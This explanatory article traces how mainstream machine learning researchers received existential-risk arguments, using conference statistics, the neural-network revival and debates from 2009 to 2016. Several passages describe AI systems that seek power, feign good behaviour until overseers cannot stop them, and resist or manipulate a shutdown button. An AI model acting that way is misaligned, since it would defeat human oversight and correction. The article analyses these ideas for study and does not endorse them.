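# The mainstream machine learning community and its uptake of existential risk arguments

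## The two research communities and what inertia means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn rules from data, rather than following rules written by people as in older methods. Nearly everything now called AI uses it, from image recognition to chatbots. Some researchers and philosophers have long argued that the field's success could end in disaster, because a system that outperforms people at most tasks might pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. They use the term "existential risk" for the worst outcomes, which include human extinction and any similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future.

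The mainstream machine learning community consists of the researchers, in universities and in industry, who publish at the main AI conferences and journals or review for them. The AI safety community is a smaller network of people whose main motive is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Some people belong to both, but those who took this danger seriously mostly gathered outside the institutions of machine learning, since researchers there mostly worked on other things. The way the mainstream community works explains a good deal about how far the safety community's arguments have reached it and why they have sometimes spread slowly.

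### The size of each community

The field's three main annual conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS began in Denver in 1987 with about 600 scientists and 90 papers. For the fortieth edition, in December 2026, *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) puts attendance at about 35,000 across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, and counts 7,896 papers in the main track.

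Most of that growth is recent. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) reported a rise of more than two thirds in a single year. Submissions to ICML appear to have doubled from 2025 to 2026, but this compares an official 2026 figure (ICML, 2026) with a 2025 figure from an unofficial tracker, Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*.

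| Conference | Submitted 2025 | Accepted 2025 | Submitted 2026 | Accepted 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 21,575 | 5,290 | n/a | 7,896 |
| ICML | 12,107 | 3,260 | 24,661 | 6,552 |
| ICLR | 11,603 | 3,704 | 19,525 | 5,357 |

Together the three conferences accepted about 12,250 papers in 2025 and 19,800 in 2026. These totals are approximate, because Sokolov and Kogan counted the 2026 NeurIPS papers themselves from the reviewing site OpenReview, and their ICML figure is 200 lower than the official one. If NeurIPS again accepted about a quarter of submissions, it received about 32,000 in 2026.

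People are harder to count than papers. The best available number is a by-product of a University College London survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) identified 165,226 distinct authors of AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, an open repository where researchers share work before peer review. The usual source for the safety community is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). Stephen McAleese listed the organisations he knew of and estimated the staff at each, arriving at roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, 1,100 in all. His figure for 2022 was 400.

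Dividing the arXiv total by McAleese's count gives about 150 machine learning authors for each full-time safety worker, or about 275 if only the technical safety researchers count. This ratio is reliable only to about an order of magnitude. The arXiv total includes anyone who put their name on at least one paper in four years, so a student who co-wrote one paper in 2020 and then left the field counts the same as a professor with sixty. McAleese counted working time, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. The arXiv total also includes scientists from other disciplines who apply AI tools, social scientists who study AI, and any safety researchers who post papers there. It stops in early 2024, before the steepest growth at the conferences.

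The safety count has the opposite fault of leaving people out. When a reader named some organisations missing from the 2025 list, McAleese replied that he had never come across them and would add them. A search by organisation can easily miss a professor whose group does some safety work, or an engineer whose company team goes by another name. People also disagree about whom to count. Commenters on his earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, argued over which staff at policy institutes were really "safety-focused", and the estimate for one research group, Epoch, fell from ten to four. *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary compilation by the EA Crux Project, cites a much broader estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, which includes academics and staff at large AI companies. If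 that means 3,000 people, the ratio falls to about 55.

Reviewer counts allow a fairer comparison, because reviewers are active in the field in a given year. NeurIPS alone had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, nearly nineteen for every full-time safety worker in McAleese's count. The safety community is a small minority on any of these measures, but it is growing fast. Its headcount rose 2.75-fold in three years, while NeurIPS submissions grew 2.3-fold in five.

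The two communities also meet at conference workshops. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting, including a third workshop on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), one on verifying such agents, and one on making interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, more scientifically rigorous. People who aren't worried about extinction also work on these topics, so attendance is weak evidence of what anyone there believes.

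### How the field rewards work

Careers in machine learning rest on conference papers rather than the journal articles that matter most in other sciences. The 2026 NeurIPS meeting featured 88 journal papers, 16 of them from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, alongside nearly 8,000 main-track papers (NeurIPS, 2026). The journals publish more than 88 papers a year, so these figures illustrate the balance but don't measure it.

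An author whose paper is rejected by one machine learning conference tends to find another's deadline close by. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR took papers until 24 September 2025, released reviews on 11 November, closed the discussion on 3 December and sent decisions on 22 January. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives 22 January as that conference's closing date. NeurIPS told authors their results on 24 September, according to its *2026 Conference* page. This calendar strongly favours a project that yields a clean result in four months over one that needs three years of groundwork with nothing to show until the end, whatever the subject.

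A submission goes to several reviewers, most of whom are also authors. They score it, the authors reply, an area chair weighs the exchange, and more senior chairs settle the hard cases. ICLR (2026) reported in a retrospective that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for that year's conference, a little over four each. The chairs threw out 779 papers for breaking the rules, and authors withdrew 5,042. Of the 13,763 that reached a decision, 39 per cent were accepted. The chairs also had to deal with reviews written entirely by language models, submissions citing nonexistent papers, and a leak of reviewers' identities that led to threats and attempts at collusion.

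Luck plays a large part in whether a conference accepts a paper. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 57 per cent. With an overall acceptance rate of 22.5 per cent, that figure would have been about 77.5 per cent if the committees had chosen at random and zero if they had agreed perfectly, so the result was closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

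Papers on unfamiliar topics face an extra difficulty in finding qualified reviewers. The NeurIPS chairs wrote in 2025 that growth had forced them to recruit less experienced people, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with a subject whose experts are still forming a community. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, observed that the supply of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. A reviewer who is short of time and outside their specialty will probably judge a paper by how closely it resembles a normal one. Limits on submissions, meant to ease the load, may also add to the problem. For 2027, ICLR caps submissions at twenty papers per author and at one for new authors. The need for a cap of twenty suggests how much the most prolific people submit, while the cap of one affects anyone arriving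 from outside, including safety researchers.

Few researchers wait for peer review before reading a paper. Authors post preprints months ahead of publication, and colleagues find them through word of mouth and social media. An argument can therefore reach the whole field without passing review, but a preprint alone does not bring the credit that counts on a CV.

The other main force organising the field is the benchmark, a shared test with a numerical score that researchers use to compare methods. Safety advocates who have studied the field in order to change it put benchmarks at the centre of their account of its norms. They say that empirical machine learning makes progress once somebody has turned a goal into a metric, and that the first step in opening a new problem is to find a good one. A numerical score lets people compare unlike methods and notice small gains, which then add up. Human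 judgement is a poor substitute because it is slow, expensive and noisy. Their favourite example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Thousands of researchers with no interest in classifying pictures of cats competed on it, because methods that did well there also worked on other tasks.

The same advocates describe the field as closer to engineering than to natural science. Theory gives little guidance, people tinker until something works, and occasionally a new technique replaces most of what came before. They consider language-processing methods from before BERT, a 2018 Google model, almost irrelevant now. Most algorithms become obsolete in these shifts, but datasets and trained people remain useful. They argue that someone worried about AI risk in the late 2000s could hardly have written an algorithm still in use today, but could have trained students who later became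 professors.

Proponents of this description wanted safety researchers to write benchmark papers, and a picture of a field that responds to metrics and ignores philosophy supports that advice. It also generalises heavily. The same proponents complain that conference awards favour theory, which would be odd in a field that cared only about scores. Still, the core of the description matches what the conferences do. NeurIPS runs a track for evaluations and datasets alongside its main one. If the description is even roughly right, it explains much of how the field would receive an argument about machines that do not yet exist. Such an argument has no dataset, score or baseline to beat, so a reviewer could find it interesting and still have no idea how to grade it.

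When hiring, universities and company laboratories both look at how many papers a candidate has published at the main venues. Switching to a topic that reviewers do not yet recognise puts that record at risk. The risk is greatest for doctoral students, who have perhaps four or five years to build a record, even though they would learn a new subject most easily.

Funding also influences what the field studies, because it makes some questions cheaper to pursue than others. Training the most capable models takes computing power that few universities can buy, and O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI research as having become "rapidly privatised" around the time of their 2024 survey. The influence can be mild, and it doesn't require anyone to suppress research. For example, Nebius, the company behind Sokolov and Kogan's report, gave prizes of computing time to twenty NeurIPS papers in 2026, which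 its experts picked from work on problems that Nebius and its customers care about. By 2026 the safety community had its own funders and forums, which partly offset this influence for people willing to leave the usual career path.

### The argument for existential risk

The argument that the field has had to judge goes roughly like this. Companies are trying to build systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and they may succeed. Developers train such systems by reinforcing behaviour that scores well, rather than by programming in specific aims, and several different aims can produce the same good scores. A system may therefore end up with aims its developers never intended. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The argument then relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals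 would each give a capable system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes would both do better with more computers and with nobody able to turn them off. If the system also plans and persuades better than its overseers, it could behave well until they were no longer able to stop it. People might then lose control for good, and might not survive, even if the system were neither malicious nor conscious.

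Doubters dispute every step of the argument. Some expect current methods to stall before they produce such a system. Others think that trained models have tendencies that vary with context, and lack the stable long-range goals that instrumental convergence presupposes. Still others expect misbehaviour to show up early, in weak systems and cheap products, and engineers to fix it as they fixed bursting boilers. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, moderate disagreement about each step produces enormous disagreement about the whole. The argument can be divided into four steps: such systems arrive, their aims go wrong, they seek power as a result, and people fail to stop them. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, granted the ones before it, ends up at 41 per cent for the whole argument. Someone who gives each step 30 per cent ends up at 0.8 per cent, about fifty times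 lower. Neither has made a mistake in logic, but each is likely to find the other's conclusion bizarre.

### Inertia, and four ways it could matter

Inertia is a field's tendency to keep its questions, methods and judgements after reasons to change them have appeared. A field can have a lot of inertia and still move fast. Sokolov and Kogan compared the abstracts of papers accepted at ICLR, held in April 2026, with those at NeurIPS that December. The share that mentioned coding agents more than doubled, while the share on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes out before answering, fell by about 40 per cent. That is a large shift for a science to make in eight months. But papers on both topics can have the same form, with a method, a table of scores and a comparison with last year's best. If machine learning has inertia, it is more likely to be in these standards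 for what counts as a result, and in researchers' shared sense of which worries are serious.

The counterpart of inertia is uptake, the degree to which an argument changes what researchers believe, study, publish or do. Any of these can change without the others. For example, one researcher may accept that the risk is real but keep improving image generators, while another may publish on alignment because the topic is popular and companies are hiring.

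Slow uptake would most directly affect who works on safety. One per cent of the arXiv authors would be about 1,650 people, more than the whole safety community on McAleese's count, although authors and full-time workers are different units. Small shifts of interest in the mainstream could therefore add more people to safety work than years of recruitment by dedicated organisations. If the mainstream stays away, the work falls to a group too small to check its own results thoroughly.

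Acceptance at a main venue makes a claim legitimate to cite, and a subject that never appears there looks unserious or even disreputable. A young researcher who raises it at a job interview takes a risk that someone working on faster training does not. This can reinforce itself, because the risk deters careful critics as well as supporters, which weakens the arguments on both sides.

Delay lasts longest in teaching. Students learn what their supervisors know how to supervise, and in doing so they pick up a sense of which questions are worth a thesis. A professor appointed this year may train students for thirty years, so a department that ignored a subject in 2010 could still be short of people to teach it in 2026. This is why safety advocates put so much weight on professorships.

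Finally, governments need advisers, and they look for credentials earned at the main venues. If the mainstream regards a danger as far-fetched, an official who asks around will be told so. This channel may have weakened. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI. If so, ministers could hear a great deal about extinction from a handful of famous scientists and executives, while the ordinary ICML reviewer remains unconvinced and is not consulted. The other three channels may also have weakened, because a few frontier companies (firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable models) now make many of the most important decisions. These companies still recruit from the field and use its methods.

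### Telling inertia from sound scepticism

A stubborn field and a properly sceptical one both doubt a new claim at first, so telling them apart requires looking at how they behave over time. Most new claims deserve that initial doubt. The main conferences reject about three in four papers, and a science that accepted every alarming argument on first hearing would be useless for identifying real dangers. Three questions help distinguish stubbornness from proper scepticism in each historical case.

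Probability theory gives a standard for how far researchers' views should move when evidence arrives. New odds equal old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a researcher puts a danger at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, evidence of strength 5 raises the odds to 5 to 99, just under 5 per cent. The same evidence takes a colleague who began at even odds to 83 per cent. They remain far apart, but both have reasoned correctly, so the sceptic's low estimate is not a sign of inertia. After three independent pieces of evidence of that strength, however, the sceptic should be at 125 to 99, or 56 per cent. A sceptic still at 5 per cent by then either has a specific objection to the evidence or is not updating. In practice, people rarely agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, and much of the argument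 is about that.

The field's average opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind. When submissions double in a year, much of the field is new, and the newcomers may think differently. A survey that samples different people each time cannot show whether existing researchers changed their minds or new ones with different views joined.

Some doubters may not have encountered the argument. Many people have rejected the idea of a robot that wakes up and hates humanity, and they may be right to, but they may never have considered instrumental convergence, which involves no hatred. A critic who can restate the argument and say which step fails deserves to have the objection answered on its merits. Having heard the argument proves little by itself, because people can hear it often without paying attention, and those who find it persuasive are more likely to seek it out.

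Researchers' private beliefs about existential risk may differ from what they say in public. If they give a substantial chance of catastrophe in an anonymous questionnaire but never mention it in papers or lectures, the obstacles are incentives and etiquette, and more argument will not remove them. If they are as doubtful in private as in public, the obstacle is that they have not been persuaded. Researchers can also express concern they don't hold, as when they add a paragraph on safety to please a reviewer or a funder.

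Researchers have good reasons for caution about existential risk arguments that are unrelated to their careers. An argument about future systems is hard to test on present ones, and each of its steps can sound plausible while the whole remains improbable. Safety advocates themselves describe machine learning as so unpredictable that researchers cannot explain even in hindsight why many of their methods work. If that is right, confident forecasts of how a far more capable system will behave deserve suspicion, whether they predict danger or safety. Quick agreement would not show that the arguments are correct either, since a field that can double its output on coding agents between April and December can take up a weak idea as fast as a strong one.

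## How machine learning came to accept neural networks

The best-documented change of mind among machine learning researchers concerns neural networks, the method behind nearly all current AI. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and it learns as a training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors on examples. From the mid-1990s, most machine learning researchers thought the method had little future. In 2012 a neural network won a well-known competition by a wide margin, and within a few years researchers had reorganised the field around the method.

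### How neural networks lost standing

Neural networks had fallen from favour once before. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who preferred to program machines with explicit logical rules, proved that the simplest networks could not compute some elementary functions, and funding largely stopped. Interest revived in 1986 with backpropagation, a procedure that traces a network's error back through its layers and adjusts each connection to reduce it. By 1989 Yann LeCun had trained a network at Bell Labs to read handwritten postcodes.

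The later decline owed much to a rival method, the support vector machine, which appeared in 1992. It separates categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and it worked very well on the small datasets of the time. It also had a mathematical advantage in training. Training either kind of program means searching for the settings that give the least error, much like searching for the lowest point in a landscape. For a support vector machine, the landscape is a single bowl, or "convex", so a search that keeps going downhill will reach the bottom. A neural network's landscape has many hollows, and the search may stop in one where the error is still high.

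For *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières interviewed French researchers who took part in the revival of neural networks. One recalled that reviewers repeatedly criticized papers because the networks weren't convex. Another said that nobody could publish on neural networks until about 2010, and that when LeCun visited the laboratory, colleagues had to force themselves to have lunch with him. Rejected papers would also have counted against anyone looking for a job, though hiring is harder to document than reviewing. The small group around LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio relied on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which Cardon and colleagues describe as their only backer. After NeurIPS refused their papers in 2007, the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove participants there.

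Much of the field's doubt about neural networks was reasonable. A computer vision researcher said in an interview that only five laboratories in the world knew how to make them work. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) concede that backpropagation disappointed its advocates in the 1980s, and that deep networks (those with many layers) needed far more labelled data and computing power to do well. In 2000, support vector machines worked about as well as neural networks, were easier to train and came with guarantees.

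Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that around 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so could offer no insight into how to design a vision system. That objection would apply however well the network performed, which makes it a much clearer case of inertia than the worry about convexity. But these accounts come from researchers who turned out to be right, and they may remember the opposition as more uniform than it was.

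The citation record is less one-sided. Cardon and colleagues collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on "symbolic" AI, the approach based on explicit rules, from the Web of Science database and compared how often later work cited each group. Symbolic AI led from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks clearly led from the mid-1990s. Yet they date the "winter" for neural networks from 1995 to 2007. The two findings are compatible because the comparison leaves out support vector machines, and because the database covers all the sciences, including work by many engineers who probably used neural networks regardless of NeurIPS reviewers' opinions. Neural networks evidently gained citations across science while remaining unwelcome at the few conferences that make careers in machine learning.

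### The ImageNet result

In the annual ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could offer five labels for each test photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. In 2012 the network entered by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which used other methods.

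The winning design, later known as AlexNet, contained few new ideas. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes it as nearly identical to LeCun's network of 1989, but with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. The Toronto group could train a network that large because they ran it on two graphics cards made for video games, though training still took five or six days. Leading vision researchers protested that such a method couldn't work at the conference where the group presented the result, according to one of Cardon and colleagues' interviewees. When Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these networks really differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, he replied that they were exactly the same.

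Opinion then changed quickly. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the 2013 winner averaged the outputs of several large neural networks, and that by 2014 the best classification error had almost halved again. Google recruited Hinton, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start its AI laboratory. That year LeCun, Bengio and others also founded ICLR as a conference for deep learning, as work on networks with many layers had come to be called. Within a few years ICLR had joined NeurIPS and ICML as one of the field's top conferences.

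### Benchmarks and the idea of a good result

A contest could settle the argument because machine learning researchers already trusted contests. Koch and Peterson trace that trust to DARPA, the research agency of the US military. In the 1980s DARPA wanted measurable returns after years of funding rule-based AI, whose proponents had promised too much. One of its managers proposed that speech recognition teams compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before, with the grant going to the most accurate. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but a statistical program narrowly beat a rule-based one in the first contest, in 1987, and won easily a year later.

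For the next two decades, researchers cared most about accuracy, but they also had other standards. Many papers included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so favour methods that learn from little data. Theorists valued simple models and guarantees about their errors. Neural networks did badly on nearly all of these secondary standards, including convexity. After 2012, researchers judged methods largely by accuracy alone. Koch and Peterson estimate that publications on neural networks rose sharply from 2013 while research on other methods stayed flat, creating what they call a "monoculture". If reviewers mainly want a record score, the safest project is to make a slight improvement to the current best network. According to *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the networks' opacity strengthened this effect because it made them hard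 to judge by anything except their scores.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* treats the same history as a triumph for benchmarking. Both readings can be right, because a shared test overcame a prejudice that fifteen years of argument had not, and it did so by leading researchers to discount considerations that a score doesn't measure. The complaint continues in *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas above marginal gains on leaderboards.

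### Conversion or replacement

The prevailing view in a field can change because its members change their minds or because new people replace them. The physicist Max Planck thought the second was usual, and wrote that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die. Output on older methods was flat after 2013, which would fit a milder version of his view, in which established researchers carry on as before and the field's growth comes from new people.

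Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tested this more directly by tracking 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012 and following their papers there until 2022. For each year, they scored how closely a researcher's new papers resembled that person's earlier ones, from 0 to 100. About 60 per cent of the yearly scores after 2012 fell between 25 and 50, so most people who stayed seem to have moved some way from their old work without abandoning it. The most prolific researchers, and those in long-standing teams, moved least.

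Researchers had little immediate reason to change direction. After 2012, each ten-point increase in similarity to their earlier work was associated with a fall of about 1.8 percentile points in citation rank, but this penalty was near zero until 2015 and grew slowly after that. Those who kept to their old lines of research also published more papers. The citation penalty is somewhat uncertain. When Bao and colleagues compared matched pairs of researchers, it shrank to about one point, which could be due to chance. The similarity scores also don't measure belief, so a researcher who added a neural network to an old project to satisfy a reviewer would appear to have been persuaded.

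The change also did not depend on stubborn researchers leaving. Many of the cohort stopped publishing at the two conferences, but those who did tended to be junior researchers with few papers and citations. Researchers' attachment to their earlier topics was not clearly related to whether they left.

The most careful study of what happens when leading scientists die comes from medicine and biology. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They defined 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers and matched them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. They then compared how output changed in the two groups after the date of death, using a method called difference-in-differences, which removes trends that affect both groups alike.

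Papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The number of their papers that ended up in the top 1 per cent for citations rose more, by an estimated 38 per cent. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Most of the new arrivals were established scientists from other subfields rather than beginners. The stars had apparently not been blocking them on purpose, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a funding panel and three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure.

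This only partly supports Planck. The study covers ordinary research within a settled framework, and Bao and colleagues note that tests on scientific revolutions have found little evidence that established scientists accept new theories more slowly. They mention plate tectonics, which senior geologists accepted faster than junior ones.

Newcomers alone can also shift the average opinion of a fast-growing field, and an illustrative calculation, the author's own and not drawn from any of these studies, gives a sense of how far. Suppose that nobody in a field changes their mind, nobody leaves, the field grows at a rate g each year, and a share p of newcomers adopts a new idea. After t years the original members make up (1 + g)^−t of the field and newcomers make up the rest, so the share of the whole field that has adopted the idea is

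p(1 − (1 + g)^−t)

If the field grows by 25 per cent a year and half of newcomers adopt the idea, the formula gives a share of about 34 per cent after five years. That growth rate is a little high, since NeurIPS submissions rose by about 18 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025. Even if every newcomer adopted the idea, the share after five years would be 67 per cent, so a faster or more complete takeover would require established researchers to convert or leave.

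The calculation treats newcomers as free to choose, but established researchers train most of them, and growth speeds up change only to the extent that students can adopt ideas their supervisors don't hold. Suppose that half of newcomers take on the field's existing views and the other half still adopt the idea at the original rate of 50 per cent. In the first year hardly anyone in the field holds the idea, so p falls to 25 per cent. It recovers slowly as adopters begin to train students, reaching 34 per cent in the fifth year. After five years, about 20 per cent of the whole field holds the idea, compared with 34 per cent in the original calculation. If four fifths of newcomers inherit the prevailing view, the share is about 9 per cent.

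### Why a warning could not win the same way

People who feel ignored by the field often cite the neural network story, but it is weak evidence that they are right. Historians take more interest in dismissed ideas that later succeeded than in the many that were rightly dismissed. The researchers who lived through the episode drew no common lesson from it about AI risk. Hinton and Bengio later warned publicly of catastrophe, while LeCun rejected the idea.

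The larger difference is in the kind of evidence available. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning, and says that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood. Sceptics were already competing on ImageNet when the Toronto group entered. Krizhevsky and colleagues released their code, so a doubter with suitable graphics cards could train a similar network in a week. Anyone who switched to the new method could also expect better scores the following year.

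There is no such test for a warning that a future system may escape human control, and nobody could safely run the decisive experiment even once the system existed. If precautions worked, the outcome would look much the same as if the danger had never been real. Taking the warning seriously in 2012 would also not have improved a researcher's results on ImageNet.

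## How AI researchers received superintelligence warnings, 2009 to 2016

The profession's first organised look at the warnings began in 2008, while neural networks were still out of favour. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its topics included what people now call superintelligence, a machine intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Over the next eight years, a bestselling book presented the warnings, a distinguished computer scientist argued for them, and thousands of people signed an open letter about them. Many researchers still thought the warnings premature in 2016, for reasons that varied widely in quality.

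### The AAAI panel

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, all from within the field. None came from the organisations then issuing the warnings, and two members, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, later became some of the best-known doubters of those warnings. The group met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), played down the parallel. The biologists had met during a moratorium and faced urgent decisions, while AI researchers called their progress somewhat disappointing.

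One subgroup considered the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about this and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on shorter-term problems. It also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion to help people study how likely one was.

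The interim report mentions a rationale for the scientists' comfort but does not explain it, so an outsider could not tell which step of the argument the panel thought would fail. Lack of evidence alone evidently did not rule out concern about a risk, since a second subgroup recommended research on malicious software that learns about its victims, although the chairs knew of no such attack.

Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel led to the much longer Stanford project of that name. A 2016 report from the project described superhuman robots as nowhere on the horizon and probably not even possible. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, found this astonishing. He wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that serious AI researchers had never before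 publicly called the field's own goal impossible, and that the report gave no argument for doing so.

### *Superintelligence* and its critics

Russell began raising the issue in public at an AI conference in 2013. In April 2014 he co-wrote a newspaper article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. His version of the argument relies on very little philosophy. A program that optimises a function of many variables, when its objective includes only some of them, will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, a routing program that minimises only delivery time will choose its vehicles' top speed, because its objective does not include fuel use or pedestrian safety.

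The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* a few months after that article. He thought a machine that reached human-level intelligence might quickly go far beyond it, and he argued that simple instructions could go badly wrong. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells his best-known example, in which a machine built to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't help, because the machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly and so has a reason to use all available resources on recounting. Bostrom also proposed the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

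Brundage (2015), writing from a science policy centre, reviewed the book favourably in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, was much more critical. His *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) praised the book's survey of possible routes to advanced AI but attacked four of its assumptions.

Davis first objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity and writes differential equations for its growth. He argued that making a machine faster does not obviously make it more intelligent, because a computer that is ten times slower can do the same things given ten times as long. He also doubted that more intelligence would bring proportionally more power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without a spectacular gain in control over the world, so a superintelligence might surpass people only as an elephant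 surpasses a mouse, with a bigger brain but not vastly more control. He did not accept that a superintelligence could do almost anything, including outwit eight billion people who objected to being enslaved.

The fourth assumption was that giving a computer an ethical point of view is especially hard, but Davis thought it one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, so its makers could tell it to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable people would seriously disapprove of. He specified dead people so that the machine could not alter their opinions. As a separate precaution, he suggested that robot builders could hide a device inside the robot that cuts its power on a signal.

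The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety organisations, replied that Davis had exaggerated. Its *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom never called general intelligence easy to build or said it could be infinite. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the question about power.

Davis was right that machines would learn about ethics along with everything else. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, picked up a workable knowledge of human moral judgements without anyone defining "good" in code. The orthogonality thesis has held up better on the question of whether a system acts on that knowledge. In Russell's illustration, making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

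An off switch is harder to design than it looks, at least for a machine that maximises a numerical score. Burden and colleagues describe an analysis by Soares and others of such a machine with a shutdown button. If shutdown scores lower than carrying on, the machine has a reason to resist. If shutdown scores higher, it has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If the two score exactly the same, it has a reason to gamble, since it can force a shutdown whenever a gamble goes badly. This result doesn't refute Davis, because his hidden device does not depend on the machine's cooperation, but the device suits a robot better than software running in several data centres.

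LeCun raised a related objection, that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied with instrumental convergence, which requires no such instinct. That argument does depend on machines having consistent goals, and Burden and colleagues note that humans do not obviously maximise anything. The dispute has continued. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent.

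However, Davis had no objection to restrictions that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence. He said in 2014 that these would not affect any work in the foreseeable future, but they would greatly limit researchers now.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 AI researchers and people warning about superintelligence met over a long weekend in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute, a new body devoted to extreme risks from technology, organised the conference, and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows how carefully the organisers approached AI researchers. Their scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research and both chairs of the AAAI panel. They kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating anyone's remarks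 without permission. Only one of the five main sessions dealt with an intelligence explosion, and others covered economics and law.

Bart Selman of Cornell, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, spoke in that session. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that in 2009 the panel had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. He added that researchers had not predicted the success of neural networks. He did not list Bostrom's arguments among the causes, which suggests that research results changed opinion more than those arguments did. However, Selman offered no survey, and his audience was already interested enough in the subject to travel to Puerto Rico.

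Selman also saw no agreement about what to do. The biologists at Asilomar could contain their experiments and ban a few of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous killer drones, but not the face recognition and navigation that such drones use, since both have many ordinary purposes. He thought building safeguards into systems was more promising.

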